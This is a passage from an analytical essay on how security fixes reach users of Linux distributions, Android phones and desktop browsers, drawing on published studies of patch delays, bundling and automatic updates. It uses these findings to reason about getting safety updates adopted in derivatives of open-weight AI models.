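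Li and colleagues are more wary of such filtering. Debian takes fixes only for the parts of the kernel that it enables, which is why it had the lowest patch rate in their study. If Debian or somebody building on it later enables another part, that part may have missed years of fixes. The kernel documentation also says that developers test the released changes together, and that one bug may need several fixes, some of which may never get a CVE number.

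AI may help with the sorting. Alsawaf (2026), who works on the kernel at the distribution company CIQ, had several Claude models examine the 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of July. A cheap model dismissed 214 from their descriptions. Stronger models read the code for the rest, narrowed them to 27, and then tried to disprove those findings. Nine made the final list of serious bugs, all limited to particular hardware or set-ups. The work cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE, and found none that called for an emergency update on ordinary systems. The standard severity scores would not have been much help, since Copy Fail's score of 7.8 out of 10 did not make it stand out.

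Some of the dismissals look doubtful for a distribution on an old kernel. For example, the report describes one bug as real and potentially serious but dismisses it because upstream has already fixed it. Upstream has already fixed practically every bug with a kernel CVE number, since the developers normally assign the number only after releasing a fix, but a distribution needs to know whether its own version still has the bug.

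### Paying for fixes without features

Li and colleagues suspect that a distribution's choice of approach depends on money. Fedora and Arch rely on their communities and can't afford to maintain an old kernel, so they keep moving to new kernels. Companies such as Amazon and SUSE have customers who want a stable system, and can pay staff to provide it. For its 5.3 kernel, SUSE copied about 33 changes a day directly from mainline.

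Debian doesn't fit this explanation, because volunteers run it and it still stays on one version. It can do so because the kernel's long-term maintainers choose and adapt most of the fixes once, for everybody.

Business customers weaken the case for bundling. Under the earlier condition, G > C + L, a bank that runs its servers on Linux has a negative L because it wants the security fix. But its G is low because it has little use for most new kernel features, and its C is high because a new version means testing everything again. Bundling the fix with new features therefore makes the bank less likely to take it. If upstream offers the fix alone, C falls and the bank accepts.

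A hospital with a carefully tested chatbot may be in much the same position. It might welcome a fix that makes the chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice, but if the fix comes only in a new model, the hospital has to test the whole product again. A model developer could serve such customers by supporting an older model long-term and giving it only small safety updates. Experience with Linux suggests that some of them would pay for this. The comparison doesn't extend to people who want what the safety change removes, because hardly any kernel user wants to keep a security hole.

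Some Linux systems get neither fixes nor new versions. Peter Gutmann, whom Meissner quotes, has a device with kernel 4.9.337 that was still on sale in July 2026. Its manufacturer had to write special code for unusual hardware, and Gutmann says companies in that position tend to leave a kernel alone once it works.

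## Android: delayed fixes and the conditions Google attached to its apps

Android phones run a modified Linux kernel with extra code for each phone's chips, camera and modem. Google develops Android and publishes most of its source code, but companies such as Samsung and Xiaomi make most of the phones and decide when to update them. A fix may have to pass through five organisations before it reaches a user, and in the late 2010s this often took more than six months. Google has since shortened parts of this process by redesigning Android to reduce phone makers' work and by attaching conditions to the apps that phone makers wanted, above all its app store, Google Play.

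### How a fix reaches a phone

Google usually takes Linux kernel fixes from the long-term branches into its Android kernel. Qualcomm, whose chips run many Android phones, merges Google's kernel into its main version, then copies fixes into separate branches for particular chips and Android versions. The phone maker builds its software from one of these branches, adds its own changes and tests the result. A mobile carrier may test it again before users can install it. Fixes for Qualcomm's own code start at Qualcomm.

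Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) timed these steps in *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem*. Phone makers seldom publish the history of their code, so the researchers improved a tool that detects fixes in compiled software. They searched more than 600 kernel images from over 20 phone models for fixes to about 400 vulnerabilities that Google had listed up to May 2019.

More than half of the fixes for Linux flaws took at least 200 days to reach the phones after they were first published, and between 10% and 30% took over a year. Google's step was short, partly because Greg Kroah-Hartman helps maintain both the long-term Linux branches and the Android kernel. Qualcomm was much slower. In its version of the 4.4 kernel, about 80% of Linux fixes took at least 100 days to get from the main version to the branch for a particular chip.

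Qualcomm moved fixes for its own code faster, probably because its staff already knew which ones mattered. But phone makers took at least another 100 days to ship 70% to 90% of these fixes. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that severe flaws were fixed faster. They also compared eight expensive phones from 2017 with the same kernel version. Google's Pixel 2 and Sony's phone got fixes soonest, and the Xiaomi, Oppo and LG phones got them last, so the delay depended partly on the phone maker.

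A phone could get regular software updates without security fixes. Xiaomi released updates for its cheap Redmi 4 until March 2019 but stopped including security fixes in early 2018.

### A fix that came with Android 9

Sometimes a new Android version contained a fix that nobody had recognised as important. One kernel flaw, CVE-2019-2215, let an attacker take full control of a phone. Linux developers fixed it in the main Linux kernel on 1 February 2018, and Google copied the fix into its Android kernel five days later. Nobody had labelled the change as a security fix, and Google announced the vulnerability only in October 2019, after Project Zero, its team for finding security flaws, alerted the Android developers.

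Qualcomm had two kernel branches for the chip in Samsung's Galaxy S8. It was still preparing the Android 9 branch, so it regularly merged everything from Google's kernel into it, including this fix on 7 March 2018. The Android 8 branch was already finished and took only selected fixes. Qualcomm didn't know that this fix mattered and never added it there.

Galaxy S8 owners who upgraded to Android 9 therefore got the fix without Samsung knowing it was there. Phones that stayed on Android 8 remained vulnerable unless their makers found the fix elsewhere. Fedora users were similarly lucky with Copy Fail, but phone owners have to wait for the manufacturer to offer a new Android version.

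### From Google's bulletin to the user

Google has listed Android fixes in a monthly security bulletin since August 2015. It told phone makers about the fixes at least a month before each bulletin. Delays measured from the bulletin look much shorter than Zhang and colleagues' figures because a fix has often existed for months before the bulletin lists it.

In *Deploying Android Security Updates*, Jones, Yen and colleagues (2020) followed 274 phone models from 25 makers at the four largest US carriers between August 2015 and December 2019. Carriers released updates a median of 24 days after the security bulletin. Attackers often need less time, since most exploits appear within two weeks of a vulnerability's disclosure.

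Updates took a median of 11 more days to show up on users' phones. Jones and colleagues measured this from the logs of a social network's app, which users opened about every six days, so some of the delay is the time until they next opened it. Carriers also release updates in stages. Users probably caused little of the delay.

The 24 days understate the wait for many fixes, because the average model received updates for only 35% of the bulletins. When a phone maker skips a bulletin, users normally get those fixes only in a later update.

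*50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) has the best data on how support changes as phones age. It covers 367,000 update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google devices, though about 97% of the records are Samsung's. Samsung typically starts a phone on monthly updates, then moves it to quarterly and finally twice-yearly ones.

| Samsung's update schedule | Average number of updates received | Average delay after the bulletin |
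|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 42 days |
| Twice a year | 4 | 62 days |

Even among phones on the same monthly support schedule, updates were far fewer and slower to arrive in some countries. Phones in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received 15 to 17 updates over about three years, with delays of around 50 days. In the five best-served countries, including Luxembourg and India, phones received 37 to 39, with delays of about 20 days.

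Jones and colleagues found large differences between carriers. The median delay for the same Motorola models was 10 days at T-Mobile and 37 days at AT&T. Acar and colleagues found that carrier-branded Samsung phones on monthly support waited an average of 29 days, compared with 26 days for other Samsung phones. The two studies can both be right, because the 29-day average covers 109 carriers worldwide and doesn't show how much individual carriers differ.

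Acar and colleagues estimate that two years after support ends, the average device has 382 known vulnerabilities, about 50 of them critical. They matched public lists of vulnerabilities to each device's Android version and chip without testing the devices, so some may not be exploitable.

### Who pays for a new Android version

Many users seem to want new Android versions. Google released Android 10 on 3 September 2019, but none of the four US carriers offered it until mid-December. Owners of Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones then had it within eight days on average. (The data end on 31 December, so they miss anyone who took longer than about two weeks.)

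The phone maker does most of the work of preparing an upgrade. Once it has drivers for the new version from the chip maker, it has to adapt its own features, check that the phone still meets standards such as Wi-Fi, and pass the carriers' tests. Each combination of model, country and carrier can need its own variant. Acar and colleagues estimate that Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variants of every security update.

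The owner pays nothing for all this. The maker earned most of its money when it sold the phone, and a good upgrade may persuade the owner to keep that phone for another year. In the earlier condition, G > C + L, the user gets most of G, but the phone maker bears C and decides whether to upgrade. Better Android features therefore give makers little extra reason to upgrade old phones, unless buyers choose phones for their long support.

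AI products can have the same problem. If a company runs a chatbot on a fine-tuned open-weight model, its users would benefit from a safer base model, but the company would have to pay to switch to it.

Many phones never get new versions of Android. *Google issues Android security updates* (Arntz, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that about four in ten Android devices ran Android 12, released in 2021, or an older version. Google's fixes for October 2026 covered only Android 14 and later.

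Even Google, which makes both the software and the hardware of its Pixel phones, can have trouble with large updates. Mishaal Rahman (2022) describes in *Android Dessert Bites 8* how Google withdrew a big December 2021 update before most Pixel 6 owners had received it. The January update was also late, which left most of them two months behind on security fixes.

### Treble and Mainline

Google first tried to lower C with Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017. It put a fixed interface between Android and the code that controls a phone's hardware, so a phone maker could update Android without waiting for the chip maker to rewrite its drivers.

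In Jones and colleagues' carrier data, security updates reached Treble phones after 19 days on average and other phones after 26. The Treble phones were also newer, though age alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers found almost no relationship between a model's age and how long a given update took. But the two groups may have differed in manufacturer and price, and a company that had just redesigned its software for Treble may have been putting more effort into updates generally.

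The figures for whole Android versions look more impressive but are harder to interpret. At the end of 2019, 52% of active Treble phones were on Android 10, compared with 19% of all active phones. The figure for all phones includes many old ones that their makers would probably have stopped upgrading even with Treble.

Acar and colleagues found that Xiaomi's delay fell from 163 days for the December 2018 bulletin to 40–45 days in 2020 and 2021, and 25 days in 2023. Treble may have helped, but Google changed its kernel rules in the same period and Xiaomi may have improved its own procedures, so the effect of each is unclear.

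Project Mainline, announced in 2019, goes further by turning some parts of Android into packages that Google can update through Google Play, as it would an app. Neither the phone maker nor the carrier has to do anything. By the time of Acar and colleagues' study, Google could update 25 components this way.

In principle, Mainline removes the worst delays for these components, but Jones and colleagues couldn't measure its effect because their method relied on a version number that Mainline updates don't change. Only 11% of the active phones in their 2019 data supported it, and most of those were Pixels. Mainline also requires Android 10 or later, so phone makers had to provide one large upgrade, or sell a new phone, before Google could update these components without them.

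### One kernel for many phones

Google also tried to make phone makers take kernel fixes in bulk. Todd Kjos, a Google engineer, writes in *Android Device Longevity* that in 2018 Google began regularly merging whole long-term kernel updates into Pixel phones instead of picking individual fixes. He reports that in 2019, Pixels already had fixes for 92% of the kernel vulnerabilities cited in the bulletins.

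That is the best evidence for the approach, and it fits what happened with the Galaxy S8. The Pixel team didn't need to know which changes were security fixes, because it took every change. But Google had its own kernel experts and only a few phone models to support, so other makers might not have done as well.

In 2020 Google made taking long-term kernel updates at least twice a year a security requirement for phones launched with Linux 5.4 or later. From 2021, phones launched with Linux 5.10 or later had to use a common kernel that Google builds. The drivers for each phone's hardware became separate modules, so Google can merge a fix into the common kernel once for all these phones.

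The drivers are still a serious weakness. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Doom of Device Drivers*, examined 131 phones from seven makers, all released between October 2022 and December 2024. They looked for drivers that an ordinary app could reach, because a malicious app could attack these directly. They found 11, not counting graphics drivers, which security researchers already watch closely.

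The researchers used public code and bug reports to identify 50 vulnerabilities in seven of these drivers and checked the phones' software for fixes to 21 of them. In December 2024, 59.1% of the phones had at least one highly critical flaw for which a fix already existed. The researchers triggered five of the flaws on a real phone to confirm that an app could reach them. Phones with MediaTek chips took more than twice as long to get fixes as those with Qualcomm chips.

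The researchers tested code outside the common kernel, so their results don't show that the kernel failed. They didn't apply the method to phones from before 2021, so we can't tell whether drivers have got better or worse. But updating a common kernel doesn't fix the code outside it. Over 60% of the vulnerabilities in Zhang and colleagues' sample came from Qualcomm's code, and fixes for code like that still have to go through the chip maker and the phone maker.

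Maar and colleagues also found that makers dealt with driver flaws mainly by releasing new phones and seldom by fixing existing ones. The incentives would lead us to expect this, though it need not be deliberate. A new phone gets the chip maker's latest drivers anyway, while fixing an old one takes extra work.

The newest problem is that phones are now supported for longer than their kernels. Many phones launched since 2024 come with seven years or more of support. Linux developers had promised up to six years for some long-term branches, but they shortened the period because interest faded after three or four. Google will stop supporting its kernel based on Linux 6.6 in July 2028, less than four years after the 2024 phones that use it came out. Phone makers will have to move these phones to a newer kernel while people are still using them.

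Kjos expects the rebase to coincide with an upgrade to a new Android version, and says chip makers will already have done most of the driver work for their newer products. So phone makers can put off a rebase for some years by taking only fixes, but not for the whole life of the phone.

### What phone makers gave in return for Google's apps

Anyone can build a phone with the open-source part of Android, but Google Play, Google Maps and Google's other apps are proprietary, and a phone maker needs a licence to install them. To get one, makers had to install a set of Google's apps, pass compatibility tests, and sign an anti-fragmentation agreement. Under that agreement, a maker could not sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved, even a device without Google's apps.

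The contracts later covered security updates too. The Verge reported in October 2018 that Google required at least four in the first year after a popular phone's launch, and further updates in the second. This was a modest requirement, since the average model in Jones and colleagues' data already received 35% of the monthly bulletins, or about four a year. The rule therefore probably mattered most for makers that issued fewer updates than average.

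The licence gives a phone maker a reason to update that has nothing to do with the update itself. Let A be the value of access to Google's apps. A maker that gains nothing else from an update will still provide it if

A > C

Suppose a maker earns $100 million a year from phones that nobody would buy without Google Play, and updating them costs $20 million. The maker is better off paying for the updates than losing Google Play, and Google could demand much more before the maker would rather leave. Google's threat to withhold Google Play has limits, though, because Google would also lose search revenue if it cut off a large maker.

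Google tried a gentler approach with Android One, a programme for phones with a nearly unmodified Android. Makers promised at least two Android upgrades and three years of monthly security updates, and in return could use the Android One name. The name alone evidently attracted few makers, as only 1,048 of the roughly 1.27 million active phones in Jones and colleagues' data belonged to the programme. Those phones were more up to date than most, but the ones that got Android 10 in 2019 still waited 105 days for it on average.

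### Android without Google's apps

Some companies use Android without the licence. Amazon's Fire tablets run a *fork*, an independent version based on Android's source code, with Amazon's own app store. After US restrictions in 2019, Huawei sold new phones without Google's apps, and its sales outside China fell sharply. The same restrictions later cut off its supply of advanced chips, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the missing apps.

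A company with its own fork can still use Google's published fixes, but it should be slower to deliver them because it has to merge and test them itself and can't rely on Google Play for Mainline updates. However, none of the studies of update delays compares forks with licensed phones, and one result suggests the opposite. Phones sold in mainland China generally come without Google Play, yet Xiaomi supported its phones there for an average of 274 days, compared with 136 days in other regions.

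Xiaomi has good reason to look after its customers in China, its home market. It also sells phones with Google's apps abroad, so its phones in China are not independent forks the way Amazon's tablets are. But the comparison suggests that a maker will update phones without pressure from Google if the market matters enough to it.

### The European case against the terms

The European Commission objected to how Google used its apps as leverage. It opened an investigation in April 2015 and issued its decision on 18 July 2018. PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal* lists four sets of contract restrictions, which the Commission treated as a single continuous infringement of competition law.

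The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three practices. Google had required phone makers to install its search app and Chrome browser before they could license certain other apps. It had shared revenue with some companies on terms that the Commission found illegal. The anti-fragmentation agreements had restricted the development of other versions of Android, according to the summary of the decision in Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). The Commission said these agreements had stopped several large makers from selling devices with Amazon's fork of Android.

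In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but upheld the rest. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The court agreed that the anti-fragmentation agreements could restrict competition and strengthen Google's dominance, and rejected Google's argument that its conduct was objectively justified. According to PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* (2026), it also refused to apply the legal test on which Google had based much of its defence.

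Google defended the agreements by arguing that incompatible versions would break apps and damage Android. Fewer versions should also make fixes easier to distribute. But the agreements were in force for most of the period that Zhang and Jones and their colleagues studied, when fixes took months to arrive and the average phone missed most bulletins. Keeping makers from selling forks clearly wasn't enough to make them update their phones.

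The ruling leaves most of Google's influence over updates intact. The Commission objected to the anti-fragmentation agreements because they covered a maker's whole range of devices. Google can still require compatibility for phones that carry its apps. After the 2018 decision, Google changed its European terms to let makers sell phones running Android forks alongside licensed phones, and it began charging for its apps in Europe.

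### New timing for bulletins and new EU rules

In 2025 Google began holding most Android fixes for four large bulletins a year, while continuing to publish urgent ones monthly. The index in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin—November 2026* (2026) still lists a bulletin for every month, but their sizes vary widely. The September 2026 bulletin had 180 fixes, and 窓の杜's *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the large bulletins come out in March, June, September and December. October's bulletin had 25 fixes, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

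Google doesn't strictly follow this pattern. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that November's bulletin was even larger than September's, though it should have been small. One of the flaws let attackers run code on a phone without the user doing anything.

Quarterly batches suit makers that update only four times a year. Arntz notes that Samsung updates the Galaxy S22 series and several cheaper models quarterly. But quarterly batches also delay publication. If fixes become ready at a steady rate, they wait an average of about 45 days for a quarterly bulletin, compared with about 15 days for a monthly one.

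The change also makes future delay figures harder to compare with older ones. If makers learn of a fix three months before the bulletin instead of one, they can ship it sooner after the bulletin without shortening the total time users spend unprotected.

EU law has covered updates directly since 20 June 2025, when the ecodesign rules for phones and tablets (Regulation 2023/1670) began to apply. Makers must keep updates available free of charge for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Security updates must reach users within four months of the source code's release, and updates with new functions within six months.

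The time limit on security updates is fairly generous, since even Samsung's slowest schedule averaged 62 days after the bulletin. The five-year requirement would be a much bigger change for many cheap phones. But the regulation applies it to makers "if they provide" operating system updates, so a maker could argue that it is allowed to offer none. Regulators can close a gap like that, whereas Google has to weigh every new demand against its business with the phone makers.

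### What an open-weight developer could copy

An open-weight developer can write update terms into its licence, as Stability AI did with its short-lived clause about using the latest version. Google's terms were much stronger because phone makers needed a Google Play licence for each new phone, and Google could refuse it. Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights already has everything required to run it, so the developer would have to find them and go to court to enforce the terms.

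To get similar influence, the developer would have to offer something that downstream companies continue to need, such as a hosted search tool that works with the model, cheap fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, or early access to the next weights. The developer could reserve these for companies that promise to move to each new release within six months and retire products based on the old one. This would appeal to businesses with products to maintain, but it would have little effect on hobbyists and none on people who want what the safety change removes.

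The developer also controls its brand, so it could let only derivatives of a supported release use the model family's name or an official badge. Judging by Android One, this would attract some companies that intended to keep up to date anyway.

Google's technical remedies are harder to imitate for AI models. Treble works because a defined interface separates Android from a phone's hardware code, so a maker can replace one and keep the other. No such interface separates fine-tuning from a model's safety training, because both change the same weights. Adapters are separate files, but even they are tied to their base model.

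Mainline has no counterpart for weights that people run on their own machines. Google can update a phone because the phone regularly connects to Google Play and installs updates from it, but a model file has no such connection to its developer. A developer could move a safeguard, such as a filter like Llama Guard, to its own server and update it there, but anyone could run the weights without connecting to that server.

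Competition limits all of these methods. Phone makers outside China had no good substitute for Google Play, but developers who build on AI models can easily switch, as the move from Llama to Qwen showed. A model provider whose services became as hard to replace as Google's apps could impose stricter terms, but competition law would then become a concern in Europe. The terms would be legally safer if they covered only products that use those services and left companies free to build other products on any model.

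## Browsers and desktop software: whether new features help or hinder security updates

Android users have to wait for the phone maker to offer an update, but desktop software companies can usually offer updates directly to users, who decide whether to install them. These decisions give the most direct evidence on whether people install security fixes more readily when new features come with them. There is little sign that attractive features make people install fixes sooner, and unwanted changes put some people off later updates too. Automatic installation does get fixes installed sooner, but by taking the decision away from the user.

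### Why people avoid updates

For *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), Vaniea, Rader and Wash interviewed 37 Windows 7 users, most for about an hour. All were graduate students in non-technical subjects at Michigan State University. The interviewers described situations such as a browser prompting a restart in the middle of a task, then asked what the students would do and whether anything similar had happened to them.

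Many of the students complained about iTunes, Apple's media player. Version 11 removed a navigation sidebar that had always been on the left of the screen, which upset students who had installed it without knowing about the change. Some became wary of all iTunes updates, and one refused them altogether after an update stopped her from changing the songs on her old iPod. None of the students connected iTunes with security, but the program can display web pages, which attackers often use to break into computers, and version 10.7 had fixed 163 vulnerabilities. *Tales of Software Updates* (Vaniea and Rashidi, 2016) reports that 8 of 24 iTunes users stopped updating after the redesign, although later updates did not change the interface.

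A bad update can therefore make people less likely to adopt good ones later. This may have happened with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which followed the unpopular 2.0.

The interviews also give some support for bundling, because a fix with no visible benefit can look like a waste of time. Students were more willing to update programs they used often, partly because they wanted the latest features. They saw no reason to update Adobe Reader, which already opened their PDF files. Java updates were even less welcome. Java runs in the background to support other programs, so many students didn't know what it was for, and they resented its constant update requests. Java had received four updates in six weeks to fix serious security flaws.

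Vaniea and Rashidi later surveyed 307 people in the United States, recruited through a site that pays for small online tasks. Each person told two stories about updates, normally one good and one bad. In their first stories, 242 people had installed the update and 61 had not. Of those who installed it, 49% said they always install updates, 24% said they had no choice, and 20% said it was a security update. Only 6% said they were dissatisfied with the version they had. The most common reason for not installing the update was satisfaction with the current version, given by 28% of those who didn't install it.

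The survey did not list wanting a new feature among the reasons for installing an update, so it can't show how features compare with security as a motive. It does suggest that giving up on updates completely is unusual, since people described delaying or skipping a particular update in 88 stories and stopping altogether in 25.

Two experiments addressed a related question, whether updates make people want to keep using a program. *The role of software updates in information systems continuance* (2016) reported a laboratory experiment in which updates with new features had this effect and purely technical ones did not. In *Continuous Improvements*, Franzmann, Wiewiorra and Holten (2019) tested 322 people online and found that bug fixes could also improve their opinion of a program. New features may therefore help security indirectly, by keeping people on a product that still gets fixes, although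 people who like a program can still put off its next update.

### What people did

People's accounts of their own updating are not very reliable. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared survey answers with records from Symantec's security software on 517,932 computers in the United States. They showed 2,092 people update messages from a set of 11, issued from 2009 to 2012 for Flash, Adobe Reader, Firefox and Opera, and asked what they would do or would tell a friend to do. The median answer was to install the update within a week, or immediately when advising a friend. The median computer installed it between a week and a month after its release.

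The six messages for Flash, a program that played videos and animations in web browsers, allow a rough test of bundling. Two mentioned only security, and the other four also mentioned new features or better stability. Computers that received a security-only message had 3.3 times the odds of installing the update sooner, after adjusting for how quickly they had installed earlier updates. Also adjusting for message length raised this to 4.5 times.

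This result suggests that bundling slows people down, but it depends on only two security-only updates. They were also the oldest of the six, from February 2009 and February 2010, so something else that changed over time could explain the difference. Redmiles and colleagues included only computers that eventually installed the update, so their figures cover delays but not refusals. An earlier study by Sarabi and colleagues, which they cite, found that the type of improvement made no difference to installation speed. The two results conflict, but neither suggests that features speed up installation.

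The survey answers did not show the effect. People who said they would install an update for its features were not significantly more likely to have seen a message that mentioned features. Many had probably not read the message closely. This is also a reason for caution about the motives people stated in Vaniea and Rashidi's survey.

Small inconveniences had a measurable effect on updating. Redmiles and colleagues compared two similar Adobe Reader update messages, one of which said that the computer would have to restart. The odds of installing the update sooner were about half as high with the restart message.

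### When the user doesn't decide

Updates spread fastest when nobody has to approve them. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used logs from Google's web servers to count the visitors using each browser version. (Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome.) The table shows each browser's best result among its recent releases.

| Browser | How users got updates in 2009 | On the new version after 21 days |
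|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically, with no way to switch updates off | 97% |
| Firefox | Automatic download, one click to install | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updater, usually with the user's approval | 53% |
| Opera | By going through the full installation again | 24% |

Chrome users would have received the update the next time they restarted the browser, whatever it contained, so the 97% figure is not evidence that they liked its contents. The figures also cover only minor updates, such as Firefox 3.0.7 to 3.0.8, and so omit the releases in which new features would matter most. Duebendorfer and Frei left out major upgrades, which they expected users to resist more because they change the interface and can cause incompatibilities.

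A fix can spread more slowly when users must first install a larger upgrade. Safari 3.2.1 reached only 33% of users after 21 days, compared with 53% for the earlier 3.1.1, because it required a recent version of the Mac operating system.

A few years later, in *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, using five years of Symantec data from 8.4 million Windows computers. The median time to fix half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. Chrome was the fastest, reaching half in 15 days, but it took 246 days to reach 90%.

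That seems to contradict the earlier figure of 97% in three weeks. The main difference is that Duebendorfer and Frei counted browsers in use that day, whereas Nappa and colleagues also counted installed copies that people seldom opened. Counts of derivative models have the same problem, since they include models that hardly anyone uses.

Different browsers attract different people, so comparing one program before and after it switches to automatic updates is a better test of their effect. Three of the programs switched from manual to automatic updates during the study.

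| Program | Days to fix half of computers, manual updates | Days to fix half, automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 26 | 20 |
| Adobe Reader | 97 | 62 |
| Flash | 158 | 107 |

Automatic updates cut the time by 23% to 36%. The automatic versions were also newer, so other changes may have contributed. The improvement is much smaller than the gap between Chrome's 15 days and Opera's 228, which suggests automation was only part of Chrome's advantage.

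Vaniea and Rashidi cite figures showing that the share of computers installing updates rose from 5% to 90% when Microsoft turned on automatic updates in Windows XP Service Pack 2. Some of that rise may reflect who had the service pack, since people who installed it themselves had already shown they were willing to update.

Automatic updates can also backfire. One person in Vaniea and Rashidi's survey turned them off after Windows restarted during a paid task, which expired before the hour-long update finished. Some users don't know what their settings do. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed about their computers with the computers' logs. Of these users, 28 misunderstood what was happening, and more than half could not manage their computers the way they intended. Some people may therefore have automatic updates on only because they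 don't know how to turn them off.

### One flaw in two programs

Many programs contain copies of the same code, and when that code has a vulnerability, each program's developer has to ship the fix separately. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities, each in code shared by two programs. The second program got its fix a median of 11 days after the first, and at most 118 days after. Most of these vulnerabilities affected both Firefox and Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, and Thunderbird never got the fix first.

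During the delay, attackers can study the first program's fix and use what they learn to attack the second. Such a delay can occur even when one company makes both programs. In April 2011, Adobe fixed a flaw in Flash six days before fixing it in Reader, which contained Flash code for playing videos inside PDF files.

Users then installed the two fixes at very different speeds. Half of the vulnerable Reader installations had the fix after 152 days, but fewer than half of the vulnerable Flash installations were fixed during the study. A user who had updated one program could remain vulnerable through the other. Nappa and colleagues describe how an attacker could send a video file that opens in an old, forgotten copy of the Flash code even though the browser's copy is up to date.

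Derivatives of one base model share weights in much the same way. If the upstream developer explains that a new release resists a certain jailbreak, people can try that jailbreak on derivatives of the old release. The upstream developer could keep the details private, but then downstream developers would have less reason to move to the new release quickly.

### Separate fixes or one package

In February 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised makers of phones and other mobile devices to consider security-only updates instead of always bundling fixes with other changes. It had collected information from eight of them, including Apple, Google and Samsung. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FTC’s Report on Mobile-Device-Security-Update Practices* (2018), the FTC's reasons were that bundled updates take longer to develop and test, and fewer people install them. Some people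 don't install them because they don't want the new functions, and others because they can't afford a large download on a limited data plan.

The FTC objected to bundling only in some cases. According to WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's publication, the agency recommended security-only updates when the benefit of acting sooner outweighs the convenience of a single package.

Vaniea and colleagues also suggest separating security updates from feature updates, but point out that most users can't tell them apart. Someone who has had a bad experience with a redesign may refuse a harmless security fix from the same company. So a company that separates its security fixes must also label them clearly and never include anything else in them. Some Java updates broke this rule by including the Ask Toolbar, a browser add-on that some users mistook for a virus.

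The opposite policy is to put new features and security fixes into one release and install it automatically. The developer then has fewer versions to support, and users don't have to judge each update. But Nappa and colleagues found that programs with several product lines, including Firefox, did not release their fixes noticeably later than programs with one. They didn't measure how much extra work the additional product lines took.

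Mozilla uses both policies for Firefox. The regular version updates itself by default and gets new features along with security fixes every few weeks. The Extended Support Release, meant mainly for organisations, gets security fixes but keeps its features largely unchanged for about a year. It suits the same kind of customer as the Linux distributions that charge for fixes without new features. But to keep getting fixes, its users eventually have to move to a newer version and take about a year's feature changes at once.

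Many organisations have staff who test updates and control when computers install them, while most home users accept the default, so comparing how fast the two groups update would not show whether new features help. A fair test would randomly offer users of one program either a security fix alone or the same fix with new features, and let them decide whether and when to install it. Mozilla or Google could run such a test quite easily.

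### From computer users to model developers

People who build on AI models differ from typical iTunes users, and software developers do seem to update their own computers faster. Nappa and colleagues identified developers by their programming tools and found that half of their vulnerable programs were patched within 24 days, compared with 45 days for users in general. But a desktop update usually takes a few clicks and perhaps a restart. Moving a fine-tuned model to a new base can take weeks of training and testing, so attentiveness alone does not ensure a prompt update.

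The evidence that new features discourage people from updating also applies poorly to base models. The iTunes users got a redesign they hadn't asked for in a program they already liked. A developer starting a project can compare several base models and pick one for its new capabilities, so bundling safety changes with those capabilities looks more promising for new projects. But a company with a working product is more like the student who saw no reason to update Adobe Reader, because its current model already does the job.

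Automatic installation is the hardest part to copy. The upstream developer could replace the weights on its download page without changing the model's name, and programs that fetch the latest file would then receive the new version. This would not reach stored copies or existing derivatives, and it could break adapters and prompts without warning. Developers who had experienced such a break could set their programs to keep using one exact version, but they would then miss later safety changes.
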